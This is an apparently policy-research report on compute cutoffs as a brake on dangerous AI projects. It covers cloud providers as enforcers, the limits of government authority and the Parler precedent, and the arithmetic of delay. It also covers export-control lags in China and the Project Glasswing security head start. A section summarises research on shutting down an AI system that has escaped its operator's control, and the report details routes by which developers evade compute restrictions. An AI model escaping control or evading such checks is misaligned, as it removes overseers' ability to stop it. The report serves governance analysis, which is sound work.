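# The value of compute cutoffs that delay dangerous AI projects without stopping them

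## What a compute cutoff is and why it may only delay a project

A compute cutoff is a refusal, suspension or withdrawal of an AI project's access to computing power, or "compute". The company that supplies the machines may choose to impose one, or a government may order it. Most compute comes from specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres. Policymakers are interested in cutoffs because these chips are expensive and bulky and few companies own them in quantity, whereas the other things an AI project needs (staff, software, data) move easily. But a developer that loses one supply of chips can look for another, so a cutoff may delay a dangerous project by months and make it more expensive without ending it. People disagree about whether such a delay is worth imposing.

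### Why developers need so much compute, and how they get it

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Training is the search for good weights. The developer's software feeds the model text, images or practice tasks, measures how far its output falls short, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. This is mostly multiplication and addition, but training a leading model takes an enormous number of these operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the threshold for reporting a training run at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a developer would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days to reach that threshold, if the chips ran at about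 a third of their theoretical speed.

Building a data centre on that scale takes a great deal of money up front, and large operators run them more cheaply than small ones, so developers often rent. The provider owns the chips and manages the power and cooling, while the customer runs its own software remotely and pays for the use. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and has committed to spending another $542 billion to $567 billion. In its stock market prospectus, the company said that its ability to build frontier models, the most capable of their time, "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute".

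Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, requires less coordination among chips than training does. During training, thousands of chips must stay in step and constantly exchange results, so developers want them alike and close together. Answering a user's question takes a much smaller group of chips, which need not wait for the rest. The mixture of chip generations in SpaceX's first Colossus supercomputer made it inefficient for training, Tom's Hardware reports, but Anthropic could still use it to run models it had already trained.

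The effect of a cutoff depends on its timing. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that serving a model takes far less compute than training it, so the sites that could run a system are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have trained it. A cutoff before or during training comes when a project needs the most compute. Once the weights exist, the developer can copy them like any other file, and a cutoff mainly limits how many copies can run and how many people they can serve.

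### Providers as enforcers

*Governing Through the Cloud* set out the idea of compute providers as enforcers of AI rules. Heim and colleagues saw that governments were writing rules for AI developers but had little means of checking whether anyone obeyed them. Other industries have solved this problem by giving duties to intermediaries. Banks check who their customers are and block suspicious transfers, and airlines verify passengers' identities and turn some away. Heim and colleagues argued that compute providers could similarly secure the models on their machines, keep records of who uses how much compute, verify what large customers are doing, and act against customers who break the rules. Few companies can host a frontier training run, so regulators would have few intermediaries to deal with.

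Enforcement in this scheme can be mild or severe. A provider could withhold compute for a large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained an approval. It could also reduce a customer's allocation during an investigation, switch off one job, or close the account and report the customer to the authorities. Closing an account is technically easy, and providers already do it. Heim and colleagues found that a provider could not single out one dangerous model and leave the customer's other work alone without looking at the customer's code or data. They claimed only that denying access prevents a customer from developing certain systems "with that provider". They thought the scheme depended on adoption by many countries, since AI work would otherwise move to places with laxer oversight.

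A provider does not need a new law to do any of this, because it can write conditions into its contracts. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply Anthropic with compute for $1.25 billion a month, and either side may end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. Elon Musk added on X that the company would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that this condition did not appear in the formal press release, and Willison, a software developer, presumed that Musk would decide for himself what counts as harm. A customer given 90 days' notice can use that time to look for other machines. The provider also has a strong reason to delay giving notice, because it would lose $15 billion a year in income.

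By 2026 the idea had spread further in research than in law. *Beyond Training* (2026) extends it from training to inference, because the same companies supply the machines for both and could in principle apply the same identity checks. The paper also cites the objection that when developers publish a capable model's weights, users can run it in too many places for a few cloud companies to control access. Privacy is another obstacle, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable. The United States had not taken even the preliminary step of requiring general identity checks by June, when CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) reported that cloud providers had "no binding obligation" to verify their customers. The Commerce Department had proposed such checks for foreign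 customers in January 2024, but AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists them as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

### What a government can order

Export law is the United States government's strongest means of controlling compute, but it reaches foreign data centres more easily than domestic ones. The Commerce Department can attach conditions to the chips that American firms sell abroad, and so influence how foreign data centres use them (Tan, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, 2026). When an American company buys chips for a data centre at home, it exports nothing, so the department has few tools to restrict who rents them. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House of Representatives, would close this gap by treating remote use as an export. Since November 2026 the department has also required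 licences for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply significant compute to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). All these measures depend on the customer's nationality, so they don't cover an American developer with a reckless project.

Heim and colleagues identified this gap in 2024. Under the executive order and the rules proposed at the time, the government could make a provider cut off foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity, but it had no explicit authority to stop a training run because the resulting model might be dangerous. State laws have not closed the gap. According to Just Security, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose what their frontier models can do but give regulators no power to halt deployment. The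 AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill that Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would go further by requiring developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). But the order would go to the developer, and a compute cutoff matters most when the developer will not cooperate.

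Colgan and colleagues examined how the authorities would stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They ranked the options in order of escalation, from monitoring by the developer, to a shutdown by the data centre's operator, to disconnection from the electricity grid. They concluded that if no company acts voluntarily, the authorities would realistically have to go through the courts to get a shutdown, which takes time. Cutting the grid connection is "at best a weak backstop", partly because data centres have their own emergency power.

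A compute cutoff is usually a backstop, a measure for use after other safeguards have failed, so the fair way to judge it is by what it adds to them. Suppose that safety testing, staff objections and ordinary regulation would halt nine in ten dangerous projects. The cutoff's value would then depend on its effect on the tenth, which is probably run by the developer least inclined to stop.

### Why a determined developer can carry on

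A cutoff takes away a developer's access to rented machines, but the developer keeps its staff, its code and any saved copy of a half-trained model, and can try other providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer turned away by one company can split its work among several, or across jurisdictions. A large developer may already be partly set up to do this. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX and has built software that assigns jobs to different makes of chip, an ordinary precaution against depending on one supplier. Some developers also own machines, which no outside provider can switch off. Others can rent abroad, and Tan describes how INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, trained AI systems on about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. Developers may also find substitutes at home, such as the Chinese-made chips that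 Beijing increasingly requires its technology companies to adopt.

How much a developer uses these options depends on how badly it wants to finish. A determined actor will accept high costs and long delays before it gives up a project. A marginal actor's project is barely worth its cost and risk, so a modest extra cost is enough to end it. A government laboratory with orders to match a rival is likely to be determined. A start-up with uneasy investors and money for one training run may be marginal, and a cutoff that only delays the laboratory could end the start-up's project. The terms describe a developer's attachment to a particular project, so a very rich company can be a marginal actor on a side project.

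### What the delay is meant to protect

Policies that use compute can have either of two aims. With a fixed-capability target, the aim is to keep certain actors from gaining a specific dangerous ability, such as guiding an untrained person through making a pathogen. A frontier target concerns only the most capable systems at any time, whatever they can do.

AI progress affects these aims differently. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given result, which is one reason Heim and colleagues wanted regulators to re-evaluate any compute threshold constantly. If a dangerous ability takes 60,000 chips today and the requirement halves every year, 7,500 chips will be enough after three years, and the authorities will have many more possible suppliers to watch. A fixed-capability target therefore gets harder to hold over time, and a delay can only postpone the day when the ability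 takes little compute. The frontier keeps requiring the largest clusters, because the leading developers use the compute they save to train larger models. A legal threshold that stays at 10^26 operations would eventually fail both aims, because the dangerous ability would come to need less compute than that, while growing budgets would push more and more unremarkable projects above it.

### Three questions and an example

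Arguments about compute cutoffs often fail to separate whether a cutoff stops a project, how long it delays the project if it doesn't, and what that delay is worth. Whether the project stops depends on the developer's resolve and alternatives. The length of the delay depends on chips, prices and waiting times, and its value depends largely on what everybody else does in the meantime. Someone who says a cutoff is pointless because the developer will find other chips is assuming that the delay has no value. It is also a mistake to assume that a long delay is valuable, because it may be worth nothing if nobody uses it.

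This report uses an invented example throughout, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic rather than as forecasts. A determined developer is working on a model with a dangerous capability and would take 12 months on average to finish without interference. A cutoff adds 6 months, raising the average to 18. Without the cutoff, the developer might finish in month 8 with luck or month 16 with setbacks. In the simplest version, the cutoff moves those dates to months 14 and 22.

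In this example, the cutoff delays the project by an assumed 6 months but does not stop it. For a real project, someone would have to estimate the delay. The value of the 6 months depends on what changes during that time. If a defence against the capability will be ready in month 15, a developer that would have finished in month 12 now finishes three months after the defence is ready instead of three months before. If nothing relevant changes between month 12 and month 18, the same harm happens 6 months later.

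## How lost compute becomes months of delay and extra cost

A developer that loses compute can move to other machines, continue on what it has left, or wait until the same result takes less compute. It will normally choose the quickest option it can afford. The delay from a cutoff is therefore the shortest of the three, and blocking one option adds little delay if another is nearly as quick.

In the invented example, suppose the cutoff comes in month 6, with six months of work left, and removes half of the developer's chips. If nobody will sell the developer replacements within a year, it can continue at half speed. The remaining six months of work then take twelve, so it finishes in month 18 instead of month 12, the 6-month delay assumed earlier. If it finds new chips after two months, the delay shrinks to one month, because it still does one month's worth of work in those two months.

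### Moving to another supplier

To move, a developer must find a provider with enough suitable chips and agree a contract. It must then copy its code, data and latest saved weights to the new machines and get its software running there. There seems to be no public case of a provider cutting off a frontier training run, so the closest evidence comes from other kinds of customer.

Parler, a social network popular with the American right, ran on Amazon's cloud. After rioters attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Amazon concluded that Parler was failing to remove calls for violence. It suspended Parler's account late on January 10, with little more than a day's notice. Several large hosting companies refused to host Parler. It came back on February 15 with a small provider called SkySilk, after about five weeks offline.

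An AI developer might need much longer than Parler to find a new host. Parler ran on ordinary servers, which many companies rent out. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of matching chips in one place, and few companies have those to spare. But a large AI developer that already rents from several providers could be quicker than Parler, which depended on one. Amazon's decision was also not the only cause of Parler's five weeks offline, since Apple and Google removed its app at the same time and other suppliers left too. The damage differs as well, because a social network loses users every day it is offline, while a training run can resume from its last saved copy. Parler's experience suggests only that even a notorious customer whom the big companies refuse can find a host within weeks when the machines it needs are common.

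### Continuing on less

Let f be the fraction of its compute that the developer keeps. If the work would have taken R more months, it now takes R/f, and the delay is R(1/f − 1). A developer with four months of work left needs eight months if it keeps half its compute. If it keeps a tenth, it needs forty months, a delay of three years. Timing matters as much as severity, because a developer that loses half its chips with one month of work left is delayed by only one month.

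This arithmetic assumes that speed is proportional to the number of chips, which is roughly right. It also assumes that the project was using all of the developer's chips, and that is often wrong. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, reports that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. A developer that loses half of its compute could therefore stop its experiments and keep the main training run going at full speed. It would have fewer new ideas for its next model, but the project that worried the authorities would finish on time. The calculation should therefore set f to the share of the project's needs that the developer can still meet after moving chips from all its other work.

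### Waiting until the task needs less

A developer left with very little compute may do better to wait, because the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls as chips get cheaper and methods improve. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call this the access effect because it lets more developers reach that level. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training GPT-3, an early language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the result for a tenth of the price.

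Suppose that the compute needed for a task falls by a factor of G each year. After t years the task needs 1/G^t of the original amount. A developer with a fraction f of the original compute can do the task on the original schedule once 1/G^t has fallen to f, which gives

t = ln(1/f) / ln(G)

where ln is the natural logarithm and t is in years. If G is 3, a developer that has lost half its compute must wait 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. One that has lost nine tenths must wait about 25 months. The logarithm makes severe cutoffs less effective than they look, because the remaining compute is five times smaller in the second case but the wait is only about three times longer.

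The developer's compute may also grow during the wait. If it doubles every year while the requirement falls threefold, the gap closes by a factor of 6 a year, and the waits drop to about 4.6 and 15 months. A cutoff that takes away today's chips but lets the developer buy new ones therefore causes a much shorter delay than one that also blocks new purchases.

With four months of work left and G at 3, a developer that keeps half its compute should carry on, since that delays it by four months and waiting would delay it by 7.6. If it keeps a tenth, carrying on would delay it by 36 months and waiting by 25, but it can do better by combining the two. If it waits 14 months, the remaining work needs a little over a quarter of the original compute, and it can finish on its tenth in another 11 months. It then takes about 25 months instead of four, a delay of about 21. In general, when G is 3, a developer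 should postpone any run that would last longer than about 11 months, because while the run is longer than that, each month of waiting shortens it by more than a month. The formula for waiting therefore gives an upper limit on the delay, and a well-organised developer will finish sooner.

Waiting brings a small developer to a fixed level of ability, but by then the leaders have moved on, because the same advances also improve what large developers can do. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer on a constant budget with one whose spending grows exponentially. Their performance converges on measures with a ceiling, such as a test scored out of 100, but the leader can stay ahead permanently on measures without one, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete.

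When a developer is aiming for a fixed capability, there is usually a level beyond which improvement matters little. Help with making a pathogen, for example, only needs to be good enough. A developer trying to keep up with the frontier has no such level to reach, so lost compute can keep it behind for as long as the restriction lasts.

### How fast the requirement really falls

The figures above depend heavily on G, which nobody knows well. Researchers often express it as a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a given result falls by half. This is also how long a developer that has lost half its compute must wait. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three well-known estimates of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The last comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of a given test score had been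 falling five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper chips, it attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the same threefold rate, at which a job that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 needed about 1,000 in 2024. It adds a factor of 1.3 a year for cheaper hardware, which makes G about 3.9 for a developer with a fixed budget and free access to the chip market. The waits are then 6 and 20 months.

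More recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many tests on one scale and looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. Its main statistical model gives about sixfold a year and its direct comparisons give about tenfold, according to the survey of estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho, who wrote the survey, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest prominent estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* traces the least compute any model had used to reach each level of ability, and its weighted average implies that the compute needed halves every two months.

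| Yearly factor G | Source of the figure | Wait after losing half | Wait after losing nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Ho's range | 12 months | 40 months |
| 3 | *The Price of Progress* | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main model | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| 10 | Ho's best guess | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| 50 | High end of Ho's range | 2.1 months | 7 months |
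| 60 | MIRI | 2 months | 6.7 months |

The delay is half as long under Ho's best guess as under the older consensus. Across the full range, the same cutoff could delay a developer by more than three years or by little more than half a year. Ho acknowledges that the data are poor. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, tests become too easy after a year or two, and some trend lines are based on only a handful of models.

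A developer under a cutoff may not progress at the measured rate, because the most important algorithmic improvements save compute mainly at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found this by retraining old and new designs at several sizes. The switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of the gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale). Epoch AI reports that this switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in a very small training run and 26 in one thirty times larger. For tiny models, the total saving over ten years might be only twentyfold, less than the improvement in hardware. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that some of what looks like a stream of new inventions is one old invention saving more as compute budgets grow. A developer stuck with a tenth of its compute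 would miss that part of the gains, so its own G would be lower and its wait longer.

How much lower is unclear. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolated its trend lines by five orders of magnitude to reach models of realistic size, which gave a G of about 2.2. A frontier developer that loses nine tenths of its compute would also still have far more than these experiments used. Better data, which Ho suspects is behind much of the recent progress, may help at any size. I think tenfold a year is a reasonable guess for the industry, and the figure is probably lower for a developer working alone on reduced compute.

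### Copying stronger models

A developer can shorten the delay by training its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique known as distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of its training compute. Savings that large apply to narrow skills. For broad ability, Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates a several-fold saving, though it calls the evidence patchy. Distillation requires a modest amount of text. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) were enough to distil the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

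If copying cuts the compute needed by a factor of s, the wait becomes ln(1/(f·s)) / ln(G). Suppose a developer keeps a tenth of its compute and copying saves a factor of five. The developer then needs only twice the compute it has, and with G = 3 the wait falls from 25 months to 7.6.

Distillation has limits. Smaller copies lose more of the original model's ability. On a hard mathematics test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. The owner of the stronger model can also refuse to sell access to it. Most importantly for a cutoff, distillation requires a stronger model to copy. A developer at the frontier has none, so the same cutoff delays it for longer than it delays a developer that is catching up.

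Stolen weights save more compute than distillation does, because the thief skips training and needs only enough compute to run the model. Published weights have the same effect. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. This limits the delay for a developer pursuing a fixed capability. Once any company has built a model with the dangerous ability, a developer under a cutoff may need to wait only until another company publishes the weights of an equivalent one. Four months may be too short an estimate. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI puts the frontier's pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months.

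Methods spread too, though less completely. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several competitors followed within months, some using several times less compute. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading company pulls ahead with an advance, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. A cutoff would delay a follower most just after such an advance, when it has new methods to test and little compute to test them with.

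### Paying to save time

A developer can spend money to avoid some of the delay. Suppose it spends $100 million a month renting chips and $25 million a month on staff, and has four months of work left when it loses half its chips. If it carries on with the remaining half, its total chip bill doesn't change, because it rents half as many for twice as long, but it pays its staff for four extra months, or $100 million. If it rents replacements at twice the usual price, it pays an extra $200 million and loses only the time it takes to move. Renting replacements therefore costs $100 million more than carrying on, or $25 million for each month saved.

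The extra cost might deter a marginal actor, but Anthropic's compute bill of $5.6 billion for one quarter suggests it would hardly deter a rich and determined one. The rich actor's delay depends on whether anyone has chips to sell.

Governments can restrict the supply of AI chips so tightly that money no longer helps much. According to *Beyond Chips*, a report on export controls by the think tank American Action Forum, chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Huawei, China's main alternative, lacks advanced memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China will make in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

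### What happened to Chinese developers

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese developers' experience is the largest real test of how scarce compute affects AI progress. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

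Other measurements mostly agree, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. On the tests that DeepSeek itself had reported, the gap was about two months. The model did nearly as well as the American leader on mathematics and science questions, where scores were close to the maximum, and much worse on a private programming test (44% against 78%). This is what one would expect from Fogelson and colleagues' argument about ceilings. In July 2026 CAISI called another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, probably the most capable model with published weights at its release, but still behind the American frontier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed a third Chinese model well below the leaders in hacking ability.

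Press reports from late 2026 disagree about whether China is catching up in AI. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that China was closing the gap, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, credited Chinese efficiency for the progress. In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

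These lags are shorter than the formula for waiting implies. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A tenfold disadvantage should mean a lag of 25 months if G is 3, or 12 months if G is 10. The formula alone gives seven months only if G is about 50. If copying cuts the compute they need by a factor of five, a G of a little over 3 is enough. American companies and officials blame copying. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that Anthropic complained that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, and Osmonbekov reports that federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. But Anthropic was arguing for tighter export controls on its competitors at the time, and analysts told Osmonbekov that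 copying was not the only explanation. The fivefold saving is also a guess, so the arithmetic shows only that copying could explain the short lag.

The controls' contribution to the lag is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the controls took effect, so it includes no earlier period for comparison. Chinese developers might have trailed without the controls. Ho notes that OpenAI and Google originated many of the main advances and that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Chinese companies have also got around the controls by using smuggled chips and renting chips abroad, so the lag reflects only a partial restriction. The shortage of compute may even have encouraged some of the efficiency gains that offset it.

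The steadiness of the lag doesn't settle the matter either, because the formula gives a constant lag if one side always has a tenth of the other's compute, whatever keeps the ratio there. Ho suspects that the ratio has changed little, and thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years because American companies are building data centres faster than China can under the controls. American Action Forum compares the controls with Western restrictions on technology sales to the Soviet bloc, which delayed the bloc from acquiring the technology but didn't prevent it.

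The controls could plausibly have caused a delay of several months, but seven months is China's whole lag, which may have other causes too. The lag also doesn't directly predict the delay from a compute cutoff, because the controls limit what an entire country can buy, year after year, while a single developer that loses its provider can usually buy compute elsewhere. Its delay will be shorter than China's unless other providers refuse it too.

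## Using the months to prepare defences against misuse

While a developer that has lost its compute looks for new machines, other people can prepare for criminals, terrorists or a hostile state misusing the model it is building. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts possible preparations by the point at which they interrupt the harm. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to secret files. The company can make employees' contact details harder to find, so that fewer such emails arrive, and train staff to recognise the ones that do. It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that an intruder learns less of value. These measures work regardless of who has the model or how they got it.

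### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that such preparations should be the main answer to misuse, and that temporary delays are useful because they leave time to make them. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. She agrees with them about the danger but thinks indefinite denial will fail, because any given AI capability keeps getting cheaper.

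She compares this with an imaginary nuclear technology that needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner's alternative is to treat the period before a capability spreads as an adaptation buffer. The buffer starts when people can clearly see that a dangerous capability is coming and ends when that capability becomes widely available. Toner wants governments to use this time for large practical projects, such as helping infrastructure operators rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Better forecasting makes the buffer start earlier, and limited restrictions on access make it end later. A compute cutoff can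 only postpone the end. If the authorities keep the reason for a cutoff secret, defenders get extra months without knowing what to prepare for.

Toner acknowledges limits to the argument. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, amid economic and geopolitical turmoil. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. She also does not apply the argument to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but no experience of living with machines more capable than people. The months would have to go mostly to safety research to address that risk.

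### The chance that defences come first

A simple model shows how much a delay helps. Suppose that the dangerous capability arrives at a constant rate λ and that defenders finish their work at a constant rate μ. A rate of 1/12 per month means an average wait of 12 months, with the same chance of arrival in every month that the wait continues. The chance that the defences come first is

P = μ/(μ + λ)

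because at every moment the two chances stand in the ratio μ to λ. In the running example, the developer takes 12 months on average, so λ is 1/12. If the defences take 18 months on average, μ is 1/18 and P is 40%.

Now suppose a cutoff moves the developer's finishing date back by d months. It makes a difference only if the defenders would otherwise have lost, which has probability 1 − P. They then have d more months, and their chance of finishing in that time is 1 − e^(−μd). The cutoff therefore adds

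(1 − P)(1 − e^(−μd))

to the chance that defences come first. With d at 6 months, it adds 17 percentage points and raises the chance from 40% to 57%.

| Average time to build defences | Chance of coming first without the cutoff | With the cutoff | Average exposure without the cutoff | With the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80% | 97% | 0.6 months | 0.1 months |
| 7 months | 63% | 84% | 2.6 months | 1.1 months |
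| 18 months | 40% | 57% | 10.8 months | 7.7 months |
| 5 years | 17% | 25% | 50 months | 45 months |

The gain is largest, at about 21 points, for defences that take around seven months to prepare. Defences that take much less time would probably have been ready anyway, and those that take five years will probably be late even with the extra time.

Requiring defenders to be ready before attackers have the capability is a strict test, however. The exposure columns give the average time during which attackers have the capability and defenders are not ready. By this measure, the six-month cutoff helps the slowest defences most, since it removes nearly five months of exposure from a five-year programme and only half a month from a three-month one. Being ready first matters most if attackers strike as soon as they can, but the risk depends more on the length of exposure if attacks are rare and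 random.

Faster work on defences can help as much as a cutoff. If extra money and staff cut the average time to prepare defences from 18 months to 9, the defenders' chance of finishing first rises from 40% to 57% without a cutoff. With both, it is 78%. But if defenders still average 18 months and respond to the cutoff by starting six months later, their chance stays at 40%.

Constant rates are a crude assumption, because a developer halfway through a training run is closer to finishing than one that has just begun, and a vaccine can't be ready on the first day of its development. When the completion dates of the dangerous project and the defence are both fairly predictable, a delay tends either to let the defence arrive in time or to make no difference. The cutoff lets the month-15 defence described earlier come first, but a defence due in month 30 would be late even with the cutoff.

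### The Mythos head start

Anthropic gave defenders a head start in 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software security flaws and turning them into working attacks, and the company judged that no developer had safeguards strong enough for a public release. In April, through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations responsible for important software so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join. Quartz (2026) reported the company's warning that rivals would probably reach comparable ability in roughly six to twelve months, which would end the head start between December 2026 and June 2027. Anthropic was withholding a finished model rather than cutting off compute, but defenders still had a limited time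 to prepare.

Finding flaws was the easy part. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than ten thousand serious ones within about a month. Companies that controlled their own code could also fix it quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Business customers using a weaker Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

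Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself and reported flaws to their maintainers. It publishes the totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026), records the May figures.

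| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month, while the number of reports grew by about 650 a month. The backlog of reported flaws with no known patch tripled. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear it even if no new reports arrived.

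Some of that backlog is harmless. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, and they may include false alarms. Security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Claude also overrates the severity of flaws. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026).

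One critic, VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, put the number of fixes at 217 in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwhelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), with only 15 since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, traced the difference between 217 and 629 to definitions. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger of findings, while the 629 include every patch that maintainers are known to have released, whether or not they answered the report. Progress since September looks much better on the wider count, which rose by 208 from the 421 patches Garrity noted then to 629 in November. KIberblick adds that outsiders cannot see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products, so the open-source figures cover only part of the effort.

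Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, but that average covers only flaws that had already been patched. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, three fifths of those flaws would still have been open more than five months later. If maintainers patch flaws at a constant rate, the average time from report to patch would be at least 11 months, though serious flaws may be patched faster and false alarms will never need a patch. With an 11-month average, the six-month cutoff in the running example would raise the expected share of flaws patched in time from 52% to 72%, but an attacker may need only one unpatched flaw.

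The bottleneck is the people who check and fix the findings. Reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Anthropic attributes part of the gap to limited capacity. Some maintainers had already asked the company in May to slow down. KIberblick reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, spent hours on five supposedly confirmed findings and found one minor flaw. KIberblick runs a much smaller search of its own and checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, but this checking limits how many it can handle.

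It is too early to say how much harm the head start prevented. VulnCheck found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and evidence that attackers had exploited two of them, which it takes as a sign that the danger was overstated. But few attackers are likely to have had a comparable model yet, so the head start could also explain the low exploitation. Many users will still be at risk after a patch comes out because they have not installed it.

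### Whom a restriction delays

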